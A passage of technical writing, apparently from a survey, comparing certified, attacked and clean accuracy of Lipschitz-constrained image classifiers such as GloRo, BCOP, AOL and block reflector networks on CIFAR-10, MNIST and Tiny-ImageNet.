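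For GloRo, certificate slack can explain at most about six of the 10.8 points, because the attained lower bound limits what any proof about the global constant could certify. BCOP's layers allow less slack. In Li and colleagues' evaluation, BCOP had a certified accuracy of 58.3% and an accuracy of 64.1% under PGD attack. A single-step gradient attack gave 64.2%, so PGD's extra steps barely helped. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a stronger attack wouldn't narrow the 5.8-point difference much either, and that most of it comes from the two middle factors. The 20 points for Lipschitz Margin Training probably include a good deal of slack, but the amount can't be determined without a lower bound on K for that network.

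The difference between attacked and certified accuracy also depends on how many images have leads near the threshold, so it can be a misleading measure of tightness. On MNIST, where GloRo's tightness ratio was 83%, attacked accuracy was 81.9% and certified accuracy 62.8%, a difference of 19.1 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the ratio was 47%, the figures were 32.3% and 22.4%, a difference of 9.9 points. The difference was larger on MNIST even though the bound was tighter there, partly because the radius was 11 times larger.

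Prach and Lampert trained the same AOL architecture on CIFAR-10 and varied only the target margin in the loss, so their results isolate the effect of the leads. U was always 1. With the smallest target margin, clean accuracy was 79.8% and certified accuracy at 36/255 was 45.3%. With the largest, they were 48.2% and 45.2%. Attacked accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so it was at most 34.5 points above certified accuracy in the first network and at most 3 points above it in the second. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* reports a more extreme case, a 1-Lipschitz network with 85% accuracy and 0% certified accuracy.

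Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably since 2021. The largest network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) has a clean accuracy of 81.6% and a certified accuracy of 70.6% at radius 36/255. This certified accuracy is higher than every attacked accuracy in the 2021 comparison, so tighter certificates for those older networks could not have reached it. The improvement over Prach and Lampert's largest network from 2022, however, depends on the radius.

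| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 2022 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| Block reflector layers, 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |

Both networks have a fixed bound, and the newer one is worse at the largest radius. Much of the difference between them is in how their leads are distributed, which does not show whether either network comes closer to its bound.

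The 2025 paper also reports that an attack left the network with 68.8% accuracy. This can be below the certified 70.6% because the attack could change every pixel value by up to 2/255, which on a CIFAR-10 image allows a Euclidean change of up to 111/255, about three times the certified radius. At 36/255 in the Euclidean norm, attacked accuracy must lie between 70.6% and 81.6%, so certified accuracy is at most 11 points below attacked accuracy.

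On larger data sets, adding parameters has not reliably made up for a weaker layer. Wang and Manchester certified 24.7% of Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255 with a Sandwich network of 39 million parameters, compared with 23.0% for an SLL network of 1.1 billion. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks that are certifiable by design, includes LipNeXt, a 2026 architecture that also scales to a billion parameters.
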